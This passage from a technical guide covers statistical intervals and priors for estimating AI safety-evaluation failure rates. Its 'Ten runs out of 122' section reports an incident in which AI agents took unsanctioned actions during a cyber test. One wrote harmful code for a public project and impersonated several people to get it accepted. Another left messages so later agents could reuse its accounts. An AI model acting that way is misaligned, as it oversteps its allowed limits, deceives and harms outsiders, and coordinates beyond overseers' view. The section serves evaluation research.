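The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. Both limits are quantiles of Beta distributions:

lower = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)
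upper = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

The lower limit is 0% when there are no failures, and the upper limit is 100% when every trial fails. For zero failures in 100 trials, the 95% interval is 0% to 3.6%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are often wider than necessary.

With a flat prior, the posterior distribution of the failure rate after k failures in n trials is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). Its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles form a 95% credible interval. For zero failures in 100 trials, the interval runs from 0.025% to 3.6%.

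Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the flat-prior interval for independent items, and consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative. All three take one or two lines of code in SciPy, a free Python library, so convenience is no longer much of a reason to use the normal interval.

### The simulations and their priors

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on simulated tests whose true success rates they knew. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. This produced 80,000 data sets, and they repeated the whole process five times.

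With 100 items, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. Intervals from the *bootstrap* also contained it less often than claimed. This method resamples the observed items thousands of times and records how much the average varies. The Wilson and flat-prior intervals contained the true rate about as often as claimed at every sample size.

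In a second simulation, questions came in clusters, each with its own success rate drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate. The ordinary normal interval again did not contain the true rate as often as claimed, and neither did the version with clustered standard errors that Miller recommends. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also failed, because they assume independent items. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters and integrated out each cluster's success rate had correct coverage across the sample sizes.

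Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same prior that their Bayesian analysis assumed. This guarantees that, on average, exactly 95% of the 95% credible intervals will contain the true rate, so the Bayesian intervals were certain to succeed in both the first simulation and the clustered one. The shared prior did not guarantee that the normal and bootstrap intervals would fail, or that the Wilson interval, which uses no prior, would succeed.

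Bowyer and colleagues anticipated the objection by running further simulations in which they kept the flat prior for the analysis but drew the true rates from other distributions, including ones in which the model usually did well or usually did badly. The coverage of the Bayesian intervals was generally at least as high as that of the normal intervals and often better, especially in small tests. This is a good reason to prefer the Bayesian intervals, but it does not establish that they reach 95% coverage when the prior is wrong.

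The clustered simulation also assumed very strong clustering. Its prior implies that half of the data sets have an intraclass correlation above 0.59, about the value in the invented suite. Clustered standard errors would cause fewer problems on a test whose items have little in common. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for clustered data, but Qiu's design-effect correction brought coverage close to the stated level for average scores.

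Comparisons between two models have the same weakness. Suppose model A fails none of 100 items and model B fails three of another 100. The normal interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 6.3 points, and it treats model A's rate as known to be exactly zero because A's estimated variance is zero. With flat priors, the probability that B's true failure rate is higher than A's is 94%. Bowyer and colleagues point out that only the Bayesian approach provides such a probability. In their simulations of two models taking the same small test, every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short of its stated coverage.

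### Coverage at one low rate

An average over success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 is a poor guide to coverage for rare failures, because only one in a hundred of those draws has a failure rate under 1%. The average of 92.5% comes mostly from rates at which the normal interval works fairly well. For independent items, the coverage at a particular rate is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all the failure counts whose interval contains that rate, so no simulation is needed. For 100 items and a stated level of 95%, the results are as follows.

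| True failure rate | Normal | Wilson | Flat prior | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 90% | 90% | over 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 92% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 88% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| 50% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 96% |

Coverage of the two recommended intervals also falls below 95% at low true rates. The Wilson interval's coverage drops to about 84% when the true rate is just under 0.18%, because a single failure then puts the whole interval above the true rate. The flat-prior interval starts at 0.025% even after zero failures, so it can never contain a true rate lower than that. An analyst can avoid this by taking the most probable 95% of the posterior distribution instead of cutting 2.5% from each end, which gives an interval from 0% to 2.9% after zero failures.

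The direction in which an interval misses matters for a safety decision. At a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval misses only when there are three or more failures, and it then lies entirely above the true rate, making the model look worse than it is. Almost all the normal interval's misses come from tests with no failures, which make the model look perfect. Overestimating the failure rate is much easier for a developer to tolerate than underestimating it. Someone who wants guaranteed coverage at every true rate can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider.

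### Four intervals for the invented suite

The invented suite has 12 flags in 200 responses, all from five of its 50 items. Whether the interval is normal or Wilson matters less here than whether the sample size counts responses or items.

| Method | 95% interval for the population failure rate |
|---|---|
| Wilson, 200 independent responses | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Normal, from the spread of 50 item frequencies | 0.5% to 11.5% |
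| Wilson, effective sample of 71 responses | 2.4% to 14.1% |
| Clustered Bayesian model of Bowyer and colleagues | about 3% to 14% |

The first interval uses a sound formula with the wrong sample size. The second treats the items correctly but is symmetric around 6%, although the uncertainty is asymmetric. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance of at least four failures in 71 independent responses would be about one in 2,000, so the lower limit is implausibly low. The upper limit is probably too low as well.

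The third interval uses Wilson's formula with an effective sample size of 71, which is the 200 responses divided by the design effect. The fourth treats each item as a cluster of four trials and uses the priors from the simulation. The two methods have little in common mathematically, so their near agreement is reassuring. However, both depend on the five items that failed. The effective sample size also depends on an uncertain intraclass correlation, and neither method can allow for templates that the evaluator did not record.

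The difference could change a release decision. Suppose a developer will release the model only if a one-sided 95% upper bound on the population failure rate is below 10%. Wilson's formula then uses z = 1.645, because the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. The bound is 9.4% with 200 independent responses, so the model passes, but it rises to 12.4% with an effective sample of 71, and the model fails.

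### Ten runs out of 122

A real case shows how much an evaluator can learn from counts alone. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some agents acted against real people and organisations. In the incident AISI considers most serious, one agent wrote harmful code for a public software project and then posed as several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

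The run is the natural unit for the failure rate because one run can contain several actions, and the actions within a run are closely connected. Counted by run, the rate is 10 of 122, or 8.2%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6%, which is not a failure rate. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 4.5% to 14.4%. The normal interval, 3.3% to 13.1%, is lower at both ends.

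The 8.2% is a combined rate for the seven models AISI tested. AISI reports 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the actions came from a single Sol run and the other 17 from Mythos 5, so the other nine affected runs were all Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
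| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If AISI had run all seven models equally often, the same per-model rates would have given an overall rate of 3.4% instead of 8.2%. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects how often AISI ran Mythos 5.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. A failure in one run could therefore raise the chance of a failure in the next. If this halved the effective number of runs, the overall interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%, but the published counts don't show whether half is the right figure. Unlike items in an ordinary cluster, which fail together because they share a source, earlier runs here changed the conditions of later ones, so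 a run had no fixed failure probability to estimate.

The count has two smaller problems. AISI stopped all runs after the alarm, but a binomial interval assumes the number of runs did not depend on the results. AISI also looked closely at this evaluation because something had gone wrong in it, so the rate is probably higher than in its other cyber tests. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

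The 122 runs are repeated trials of one challenge on two simulated networks. More runs would narrow the interval for those two networks but would provide almost no information about other tasks. A faulty prompt in some runs also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

The other five models had 44 clean runs, about nine per model, which is weak evidence that they are safer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated replications of the incident that the underlying problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but that results were similar in other models from several developers.

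### What to report with a failure rate

Readers can judge an interval only if they know which rate it is meant to contain. For the invented suite, 3.9% to 8.1% is a reasonable interval for the failure rate on the 50 items themselves, and 2.4% to 14.1% is reasonable for the rate in a population where one request in five is reworded. If a report gives either interval without naming the rate, readers may assume the wrong one.

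The reader also needs the number of items, the number of trials per item, and, if known, the clusters the items came from. The number of failures per item is better still, because anyone can then recompute the interval under different assumptions. The reader also needs to know which method produced the interval, since "95% confidence interval" could refer to any of the intervals above, and what prior or correction for clustering was used, if any.

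When a decision depends on a threshold, the report should give a one-sided upper bound. After zero failures in n independent items, the exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% therefore requires at least 299 independent items with no failures.

For the invented suite, a full statement fits in a few lines:

> The grader flagged 12 of 200 responses (50 items, four trials each). All 12 came from five of the ten reworded items. If one request in five is reworded, the estimated failure rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 14.1% and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 12.4%. Both use the Wilson method with an effective sample size of 71, calculated from the design effect. Clustering by template was not assessed.

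*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that can do most of the arithmetic. Its input is a table with one row per result, listing the item, the model, the score and, where items repeat, the trial. The library computes Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for independent right-or-wrong results and resamples whole clusters for clustered data. It also estimates how many items an evaluator needs to detect a given difference between two models.

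As a demonstration, Chandrahas compared every pair of nine models using their published accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Results for individual questions were not public, so he worked from counts alone, as in the AISI case, and could not use the more sensitive paired test. After a correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

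Chandrahas checked the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson code against an established statistics package. He checked the bootstrap less rigorously, by simulating 200 data sets to see whether the 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. With only 200 data sets, a method whose true coverage is 95% could easily show a measured coverage of 92.5% by chance, so the check could not have detected a shortfall like the one Bowyer and colleagues found. Resampling also fails when a test produces no failures, because every resample has no failures either and the interval is 0% to 0%. Chandrahas notes that the library's Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independence, so an evaluator whose clustered suite produced no failures would have to adjust the sample size by hand.

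### Guidance and published results

NIST recommends some of this in AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models that it published for public comment in January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

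According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names the same two sources of variation that appear in Miller's equation. It advises evaluators to consider publishing item-level results alongside averages, and to qualify their claims. It also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and test environment. An interval with perfect coverage for the sampling of items can still miss the true rate if users phrase their requests differently from the test.

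The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers wanted it to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. They also wanted each task's variance across runs reported, and the worst outcomes shown beside the average, because a model that fails rarely but catastrophically can be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly.

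In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published its first guidance on best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). Its one sentence on intervals recommends "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals" and doesn't specify which. An evaluator could therefore comply by reporting a 0% failure rate with a standard error of zero. The guidance does recommend running several trials per item, calculating how many items the test needs, and using worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

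Most safety failure rates fall outside its scope. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, tests of safeguards (including refusals), and the interpretation of results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents.

NAAIMES advises evaluators who adjust their prompts or settings to do so on separate items, and suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final result. This protects the result from overfitting, but it would leave only 10 to 15 items from a suite of 50, which makes the choice of interval more important. Zero failures in 15 independent items gives a one-sided upper bound of 18%. NAAIMES adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more.

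Evaluators can legitimately keep some details secret. A post by the Canadian institute, as summarised by AISI, argues for as much transparency as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test items about weapons or methods for defeating safeguards. Evaluators could still publish a table with an anonymous number, a cluster label and a failure count for each item, which would let outsiders recompute an interval without seeing the prompts.

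The uncertainty in the developers' percentages from the first section depends on how many independent requests they came from. Anthropic's 0.47% failure rate for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai would have a 95% Wilson interval of 0.2% to 1.1% with 1,000 independent requests, and 0.4% to 0.6% with 20,000. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, so the effective number may be well below the actual one, particularly if some are translations of others. OpenAI's comparison of jailbreak failure rates, 8.5% for Astra and 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, is much less sensitive to the number of independent requests. Even with 50 per model, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 17 to 48 percentage points.

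## How much the prior decides when failures are rare or absent

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 independent items once each and the model never fails. The true failure rate may still be above zero, so the evaluator can only report an upper bound on it. With so little evidence, the bound depends heavily on the prior.

| Method or prior | Prior probability that the rate is below 1% | One-sided 95% upper bound |
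|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | no prior | 5.8% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1% | 5.7% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6% | 3.75% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 63% | 1.1% |

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^50 = 0.05. The approximation 3/n from the previous section, which gives 6% here, is called the *rule of three*. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms gives −np ≈ ln(0.05) = −3.00, or p ≈ 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

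The Jeffreys prior gives the same answer whether the analyst works with the failure rate, its logit or some other scale. It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. With no failures in 50 items, the Jeffreys bound is a third lower than the uniform bound, even though statisticians often call both priors uninformative. With five failures, the bounds would be 18.7% under the Jeffreys prior and 19.6% under the uniform prior, a difference too small to change most decisions.

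The prior in the last row represents an evaluator who is already fairly sure that failures are rare, and it gives a bound of 1.1% from the same 50 items. The evaluator could make the bound as low as they like by moving the first parameter of the Beta distribution closer to zero.

### No failures in 1,000 responses

Suppose the evaluator now runs each of the 50 items 20 times and the model still never fails. If all 1,000 responses were independent, the upper bound would be 0.3%. But if the model fails each item either every time or never, the 19 extra runs of each item add no information, and the bound is still 5.8%.

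The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. For a given average failure rate and intraclass correlation ρ, it gives the chance that an item produces no failures in 20 trials. The bound is the average failure rate at which all 50 items would produce no failures 5% of the time.

| Intraclass correlation | 95% upper bound on the population failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.55% |
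| 0.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 5.8% |

The evaluator cannot use the data to choose a row. If the average failure rate is zero, every value of ρ predicts 1,000 clean responses with certainty, so every value fits the data perfectly. An evaluator learns how much difficulty varies by seeing some items fail more often than others, but here no item has failed.

A Bayesian analysis can wrongly suggest that a clean result shows whether failures cluster by item. With a flat prior on the average failure rate, the chance of a clean result is 1 in 1,001 if responses are independent and 1 in 51 if each item always or never fails, so the data seem to favour clustering by about 20 to 1. The ratio arises because a flat prior puts nearly all its weight on high failure rates. A model with a high failure rate is very unlikely to produce no failures in 1,000 independent responses, but it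 might produce none across 50 items. With a prior that favoured low failure rates, the apparent evidence for clustering would mostly disappear.

The design effect is also an unreliable way to calculate the bound on the failure rate. For ρ = 0.6, it reduces 1,000 responses to an effective sample of 81 and gives a bound of 3.6%, compared with 2.1% from the beta-binomial model. The bounds differ because the design effect describes the variance of an average, which doesn't determine the chance of seeing no failures.

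5.8% is a valid bound whatever the spread of item difficulty, because the first runs alone are a test of 50 independent items and give that bound. More runs without failures can only lower it, and how much they lower it depends on the prior on the spread.

The same problem affects the 40 plain requests in the invented suite, which produced no failures. The upper bound on their failure rate is 1.9% if the 160 responses are independent and 7.2% if each request always or never fails. Because plain requests make up four fifths of the suite, they could add up to 1.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate under the first assumption and up to 5.8 under the second. At 5.8 points, they would contribute about as many failures as the reworded requests.

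### Priors on the spread of difficulty

In a logistic mixed model, σ is the standard deviation of item difficulty on the logit scale. Two common priors for σ are the *half-normal*, the right half of a bell curve, and the *half-Cauchy*, which has a similar peak but a much longer tail. The table shows the upper bound for 50 clean items with 20 trials each at four values of σ. It also shows the probability that σ exceeds each value under each prior with scale 1.

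| σ | 95% upper bound | Half-normal probability of a larger σ | Half-Cauchy probability of a larger σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 32% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.4% | less than one in a million | 13% |
| 10 | 2.8% | practically zero | 6% |

The analysis will almost always report a bound well under 1% with the half-normal prior, while the half-Cauchy leaves larger values possible. The invented suite had an estimated σ of about 4.9 because one item failed every time and most never failed, so a σ of 5 is plausible. A half-normal prior with a scale of 1 would have given a σ of 4.9 or more almost no probability. Raising the scale to 2.5 would raise that probability to 5%.

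There are still good reasons to use the half-normal prior. It helps keep the software from producing absurd values when there are few items, and the items on many capability tests do differ only moderately. But an evaluator who chose it for computational convenience should not describe the resulting bound as a finding about the model.

In a beta-binomial model, the prior usually goes on the concentration, a + b, which is large when items are alike. The clustered model of Bowyer and colleagues gives it a Gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 1, so its mean is 1 and the chance that ρ is below 0.1 is about one in 8,000. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also uses a Gamma prior, but with a mean between 30 and 100 in its worked example. A concentration in that range corresponds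 to a ρ between about 0.01 and 0.03.

Applied to the 50 clean items with a flat prior on the average failure rate, the first prior gives an upper bound of a little over 3%, and the second gives 0.3% to 0.4%. The bounds differ by a factor of eight to ten on the same data. Neither group proposed its prior for this purpose. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues were describing how success rates vary between related groups of tasks, and such groups probably differ less than single items do. But an evaluator could cite a respectable published source for either prior.

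### A flat prior on every item

The effect of a uniform prior depends on which quantity the evaluator puts it on, even though such a prior seems neutral. In the first table, it applies to a single failure rate for the whole population. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) give each question its own uniform prior and then average the results. They propose this as a replacement for both pass@k and plain average accuracy.

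With K trials per item, a failure probability with a flat prior has a posterior mean of (failures + 1)/(K + 2). Averaging over all the items gives

estimate = 1/(K + 2) + [K/(K + 2)] × observed failure rate

For the invented suite, the estimate is (12 + 50)/(200 + 100) = 62/300, or 20.7%, compared with an observed rate of 6%. The 45 items that never failed each get an estimate of one in six, and together they contribute 15 of the 20.7 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, using the formula of Hariri and colleagues, runs from about 17% to 25%, well above the observed 6%.

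Separate flat priors on each item's failure rate distort the estimate most when each item is run only once. If 50 items are each run once with no failures, these priors give an estimate of 33%, while a uniform prior on a shared rate gives an upper bound of 5.7%. With 20 runs per item and no failures in 1,000 responses, the separate priors still give an estimate of 4.5%.

Vague, independent priors on 50 items imply a narrow prior on their average. A flat prior puts each item's failure probability at 50% on average, with wide uncertainty. Across 50 items the highs and lows cancel, so before any data the suite failure rate has a 95% chance of lying between 42% and 58%. This prior almost rules out a failure rate below 10%, so it takes strong data to support a rate that low. A hierarchical model, which estimates the distribution of difficulty from the data, keeps the average at 6%.

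Hariri and colleagues mainly want to rank models, and the flat priors don't affect the ranking if every model has the same number of trials per item. They prove that the formula then adjusts every model's score by the same rule, so the order matches that of the plain averages. If the number of trials differs, the order can change. A model that failed 6% of the time in four trials per item would get an estimate of 20.7%, while one that failed 10% of the time in 20 trials per item would get 13.6% and appear safer.

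The paper's experiments ran 11 language models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 trials per problem, and counted the trials each method needed before its ranking settled into the final one. On two of the sets, the paper's method needed about 44 and 27 trials on average, compared with 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. On a third set, no method settled reliably within 80 trials. Because of the equivalence, plain average accuracy would have done just as well as the paper's method, so the gain comes from averaging, not from the prior. The reference ranking was also based on the average over all 80 trials, which favours a method that estimates the same average. Pass@k measures something else and need not rank models in the same order.

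With 80 trials per problem, the uniform prior changes estimated rates only slightly, raising an observed 6% to 7.1%. Safety evaluators often have only a few trials of each item, and they usually need the rate itself to compare with a release threshold. Hariri and colleagues call the uniform prior a "conservative and reproducible starting point". It is reproducible, but it is conservative for a safety evaluation only when failures are uncommon, because it pulls every estimate towards 50%. If a model failed 80% of the time against some attack, four trials per item would give an estimate of 70% on average.

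### Reporting a range over many priors

Engineers who assess software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long had to judge systems that have never failed in testing. Some have concluded that the assessor should analyse the data under every prior a reasonable person might hold and report the lowest and highest estimates, rather than choose a single prior.

When there are no failures, there is a strong case for reporting the range of bounds that different priors give. With plenty of failures, an evaluator can usually detect a poor prior on the spread by checking it against the data. After 1,000 clean responses the data cannot reveal a poor choice, so a single bound presents the evaluator's judgement as if it were a measurement. A range of 0.3% to 5.8% shows how much of the answer comes from judgement. It can also settle a disagreement about whether the model passes, even if people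 still disagree about the prior. The model meets a requirement of below 10% under every prior in the range, and the data cannot support a requirement of 0.1% under any of them. The choice of prior decides the outcome only for a requirement within the range, such as 1%, and everyone can then see that the prior is the source of the disagreement.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this idea to language models in a method called HIP-LLM (hierarchical imprecise probability). It divides a model's work into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data science in Python. The calculation has four steps:

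- Each subdomain has a success probability, which the assessor estimates from the number of tasks the model got right.
- The success probabilities within a domain come from a shared Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration ν, so results in one subdomain affect the estimates for the others. Different domains are independent.
- μ has a Beta(a, b) prior and ν has a Gamma(c, d) prior. The assessor gives each of a, b, c and d an interval instead of a single value.
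- The assessor averages the subdomains using an *operational profile*, the frequency with which users are expected to bring each kind of task.

The software repeats the analysis for many combinations of a, b, c and d. Each combination gives a posterior distribution, and the highest and lowest curves form an *envelope*. Its width shows how much the answer depends on the prior, and the slope of the curves shows the uncertainty that would remain with any one prior.

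Suppose a coin lands heads in three of ten tosses, and someone accepts any Beta(α, β) prior with both parameters between 1 and 3. The estimated chance of heads is (3 + α)/(10 + α + β), which ranges from 29% to 43%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use this example but give a range of 31% to 38%, which is too narrow for the priors they list.

Intervals on parameters can also allow beliefs the assessor does not hold. In another of their examples, an assessor thinks a model's reliability in reasoning is between 80% and 90%, which becomes a between 8 and 18 and b between 2 and 4. The prior mean is a/(a + b), so these intervals also allow a mean of 8/12, or 67%. An assessor should therefore check what a set of priors implies for the quantity of interest before using it.

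The experiments used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two coding tests and two reading tests. Changing a and b mostly moved the envelope up or down, while changing c and d mostly made it wider or narrower. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also simulated a system with a known success rate of 58.6% and compared HIP-LLM with simpler methods. With 1,900 trials and the correct operational profile, the 90% range was 54.5% to 61.0% for HIP-LLM, 54.6% to 60.1% for HiBayES, and 54.9% to 60.6% for a model with separate flat priors. Considering a whole set of priors therefore widened the range by at most about one percentage point.

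With ten times as much data, the methods agreed even more closely. However, two of the medians published for HIP-LLM lie outside their 90% ranges. A median cannot lie outside its range, so at least some of those figures must be wrong.

These experiments show that the method is practical in cases where it makes little difference. Success rates on the four tests ranged from 42% to 91%, so each test had enough successes and failures to outweigh the priors. No experiment covered the case where failures are rare or absent, which is when the envelope would be wide and matter most. HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover agents that carry memory between tasks.

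### What clean tests can establish

HIP-LLM defines reliability as the chance that a system completes a stated number of future tasks without any failure. A system with a low failure rate can still have low reliability by this definition if the number of tasks is large. With a uniform prior and no failures in 50 items, the chance of no failures in the next m items is 51/(51 + m), which is 50.5% for another 50 items. After a million items without a failure, or any other large number, the chance of no failures in the same number again is still about one half.

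Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this kind of calculation in 1993 to argue that testing could not validate the most critical software. Some aircraft systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Even a test that long with no failures would leave only about a 50% chance that the next billion hours would also be free of failures. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that validation was still out of reach with the help of other evidence, including good development practice, the record of similar systems and models of how reliability improves as faults are fixed.

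Language models are easier to test at scale than aircraft because an evaluator can run thousands of copies at once, but the same arithmetic applies. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one request in a million would take about three million independent requests without a failure. An evaluator could easily generate that many requests but would have difficulty making them independent, as the 540 near-copies in EU-Agent-Bench illustrate. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could still see many failures at a rate too low for any practical test to detect.

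*Conservative Bayesian inference* is meant to let assessors conclude more from a test with no failures without having to specify a full prior. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set it out in 2011 for safety-critical software. The assessor supplies only one or two beliefs that they can defend. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

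Suppose an evaluator has a probability c, before the test, that the population failure rate is at most 1%, and wants to claim that it is at most 5%. The worst prior places the favourable probability c at exactly 1%, where a clean run is least likely among the good rates. It places the rest just above 5%, where a clean run is most likely among the bad ones. After 50 clean items, the evaluator's confidence in the claim is then at least

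c × 0.99^50 / [c × 0.99^50 + (1 − c) × 0.95^50]

If c is 50%, the confidence is at least 89%, and if c is 80%, it is at least 97%. With c at 50%, the evaluator would need 72 clean items to reach 95% confidence. The evaluator doesn't have to justify the shape of the prior, because every prior consistent with the stated belief gives confidence at least this high.

However, the method can be so pessimistic that clean results don't raise the evaluator's confidence. Suppose the evaluator's prior belief concerns the same 5% rate they want to claim. The worst prior then puts all its weight just below and just above 5%, where a clean run is almost equally likely. The evaluator's confidence stays at c however many clean items they run. To avoid this, they need some prior belief about a rate clearly lower than the one they want to claim.

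Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo published a version in 2013 that uses the probability that software has no faults and so will never fail. If an assessor puts this probability at 50%, then after any number of runs without failure, the chance that the software completes the same number again without failing is at least 83%, whatever the rest of the prior is. At 10%, the chance is at least 48%. If the assessor gives fault-free software no chance, the method provides no guarantee.

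This version suits a short program that someone might have proved correct. It is harder to justify for a language model, which gives some probability, however small, to almost any response. An evaluator could replace "never fails" with "fails too rarely to matter", but would then have to say how rarely that is and why they believe it.

### Wide bounds and informative priors

A range from 0.3% to 5.8% is too wide for a developer to tell whether a new safeguard works, and a policy of accepting only the upper end could keep a safe model off the market for months. The upper end also assumes that every item either always or never fails. Real suites are rarely that extreme. The programming problems that Zhou and colleagues studied had a median intraclass correlation of 0.744, and the invented suite's was about 0.6.

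The objection is fair against an evaluator who includes every conceivable prior. Some priors push the bound close to zero and others leave it at 5.8%, so the full range gives little information about the model. The objection is less convincing against the 5.8% bound itself, which requires no assumption about how difficulty varies across items. If 5.8% is too high for a decision, the evaluator has tested too few different items. Testing 299 different items once each, with no failures, would give a bound of 1% for any spread of difficulty, and would take fewer than a third as many responses as running 50 items 20 times each.

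An evaluator who cannot obtain or afford more items can use evidence from earlier models, since a new model often shares much of its training with its predecessor. Hariri and colleagues tested this in a simulation of eight artificial models with known success rates on 30 questions. They altered each model slightly to represent an update, then counted some of the old version's results as extra trials of the new one. This made the ranking more accurate when the new versions had few trials. As those trials accumulated, the heaviest use of old results made the ranking less accurate than using none.

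The updates in that simulation were small and random, and Hariri and colleagues measured only rankings. Real updates can be large. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 41% of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, and GPT-6 Astra failed 8.5%. An evaluator who combined 50 results from each model with equal weight would have estimated about 25% for Astra. That error would at worst have delayed the release of a safer model. If the new model had been worse, the same prior would have hidden much of the increase in failures that the evaluation is meant to detect.

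Bowyer and colleagues prefer flat priors for related reasons. They accept that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but say the best results require true prior information, which evaluators usually lack. They add that a particular choice of prior can look arbitrary and introduce bias.

A *mixture prior* reduces the danger of relying on a predecessor's record when the new model may differ. Suppose that record counts as 200 earlier trials with one failure. The evaluator gives 50% weight to a prior based on the record and 50% to a uniform prior.

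| Result on 50 new items | Predecessor's record only | Uniform prior only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures: 95% upper bound | 1.2% | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| Three failures: estimated failure rate | 1.6% | 7.7% | 6.2% |

After a clean run, the mixture gives almost the same bound as a prior based on the predecessor's record. After three failures, which would be surprising if the models were alike, most of the weight shifts to the uniform prior. A clean run still calls for caution, because 50 items can easily miss a new weakness that affects one request in 50. Most of the reduction from 5.7% to 1.3% comes from assuming that the new model has an even chance of resembling its predecessor.

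Earlier models may be more useful for setting the prior on the spread of difficulty. Whether items from one template tend to fail together depends partly on how the suite was written, which does not change when a developer releases a new model. Qiu's results on SWE-bench give some support for this, because older systems closely predicted the effect of clustering. If earlier models had an intraclass correlation of about 0.6 on the 50-item suite, the bound after 1,000 clean responses would be 2.1%. Overestimating the correlation would make the bound too high. Even a large underestimate, of 0.3 when the truth was 0.6, would make the bound too low by a factor of two, whereas an equally careless prior on the failure rate could distort it far more.

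If a developer has released many models, an evaluator can also test a prior before relying on it. For each past release, the evaluator can build the prior from earlier models, compute the bound from a small part of the test results, and check whether the failure rate on the full suite was below that bound. Ten releases would be enough to reveal a prior whose bounds were too low half the time, but not to distinguish 95% coverage from 85%.

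## How to allow for errors by the grader

We calculated every interval so far by counting each flagged response as a failure, but graders make mistakes. An evaluator who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct for these mistakes. Usually, evaluators have to estimate both from reference labels, and the estimates are often too rough for the correction to narrow down the failure rate much.

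### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Let t be the true failure rate, f the flagged rate, Se the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Flags come from true failures that the grader catches and from acceptable responses that it misjudges:

f = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where it estimates the share of people with a disease from the share of positive tests. The denominator, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth.

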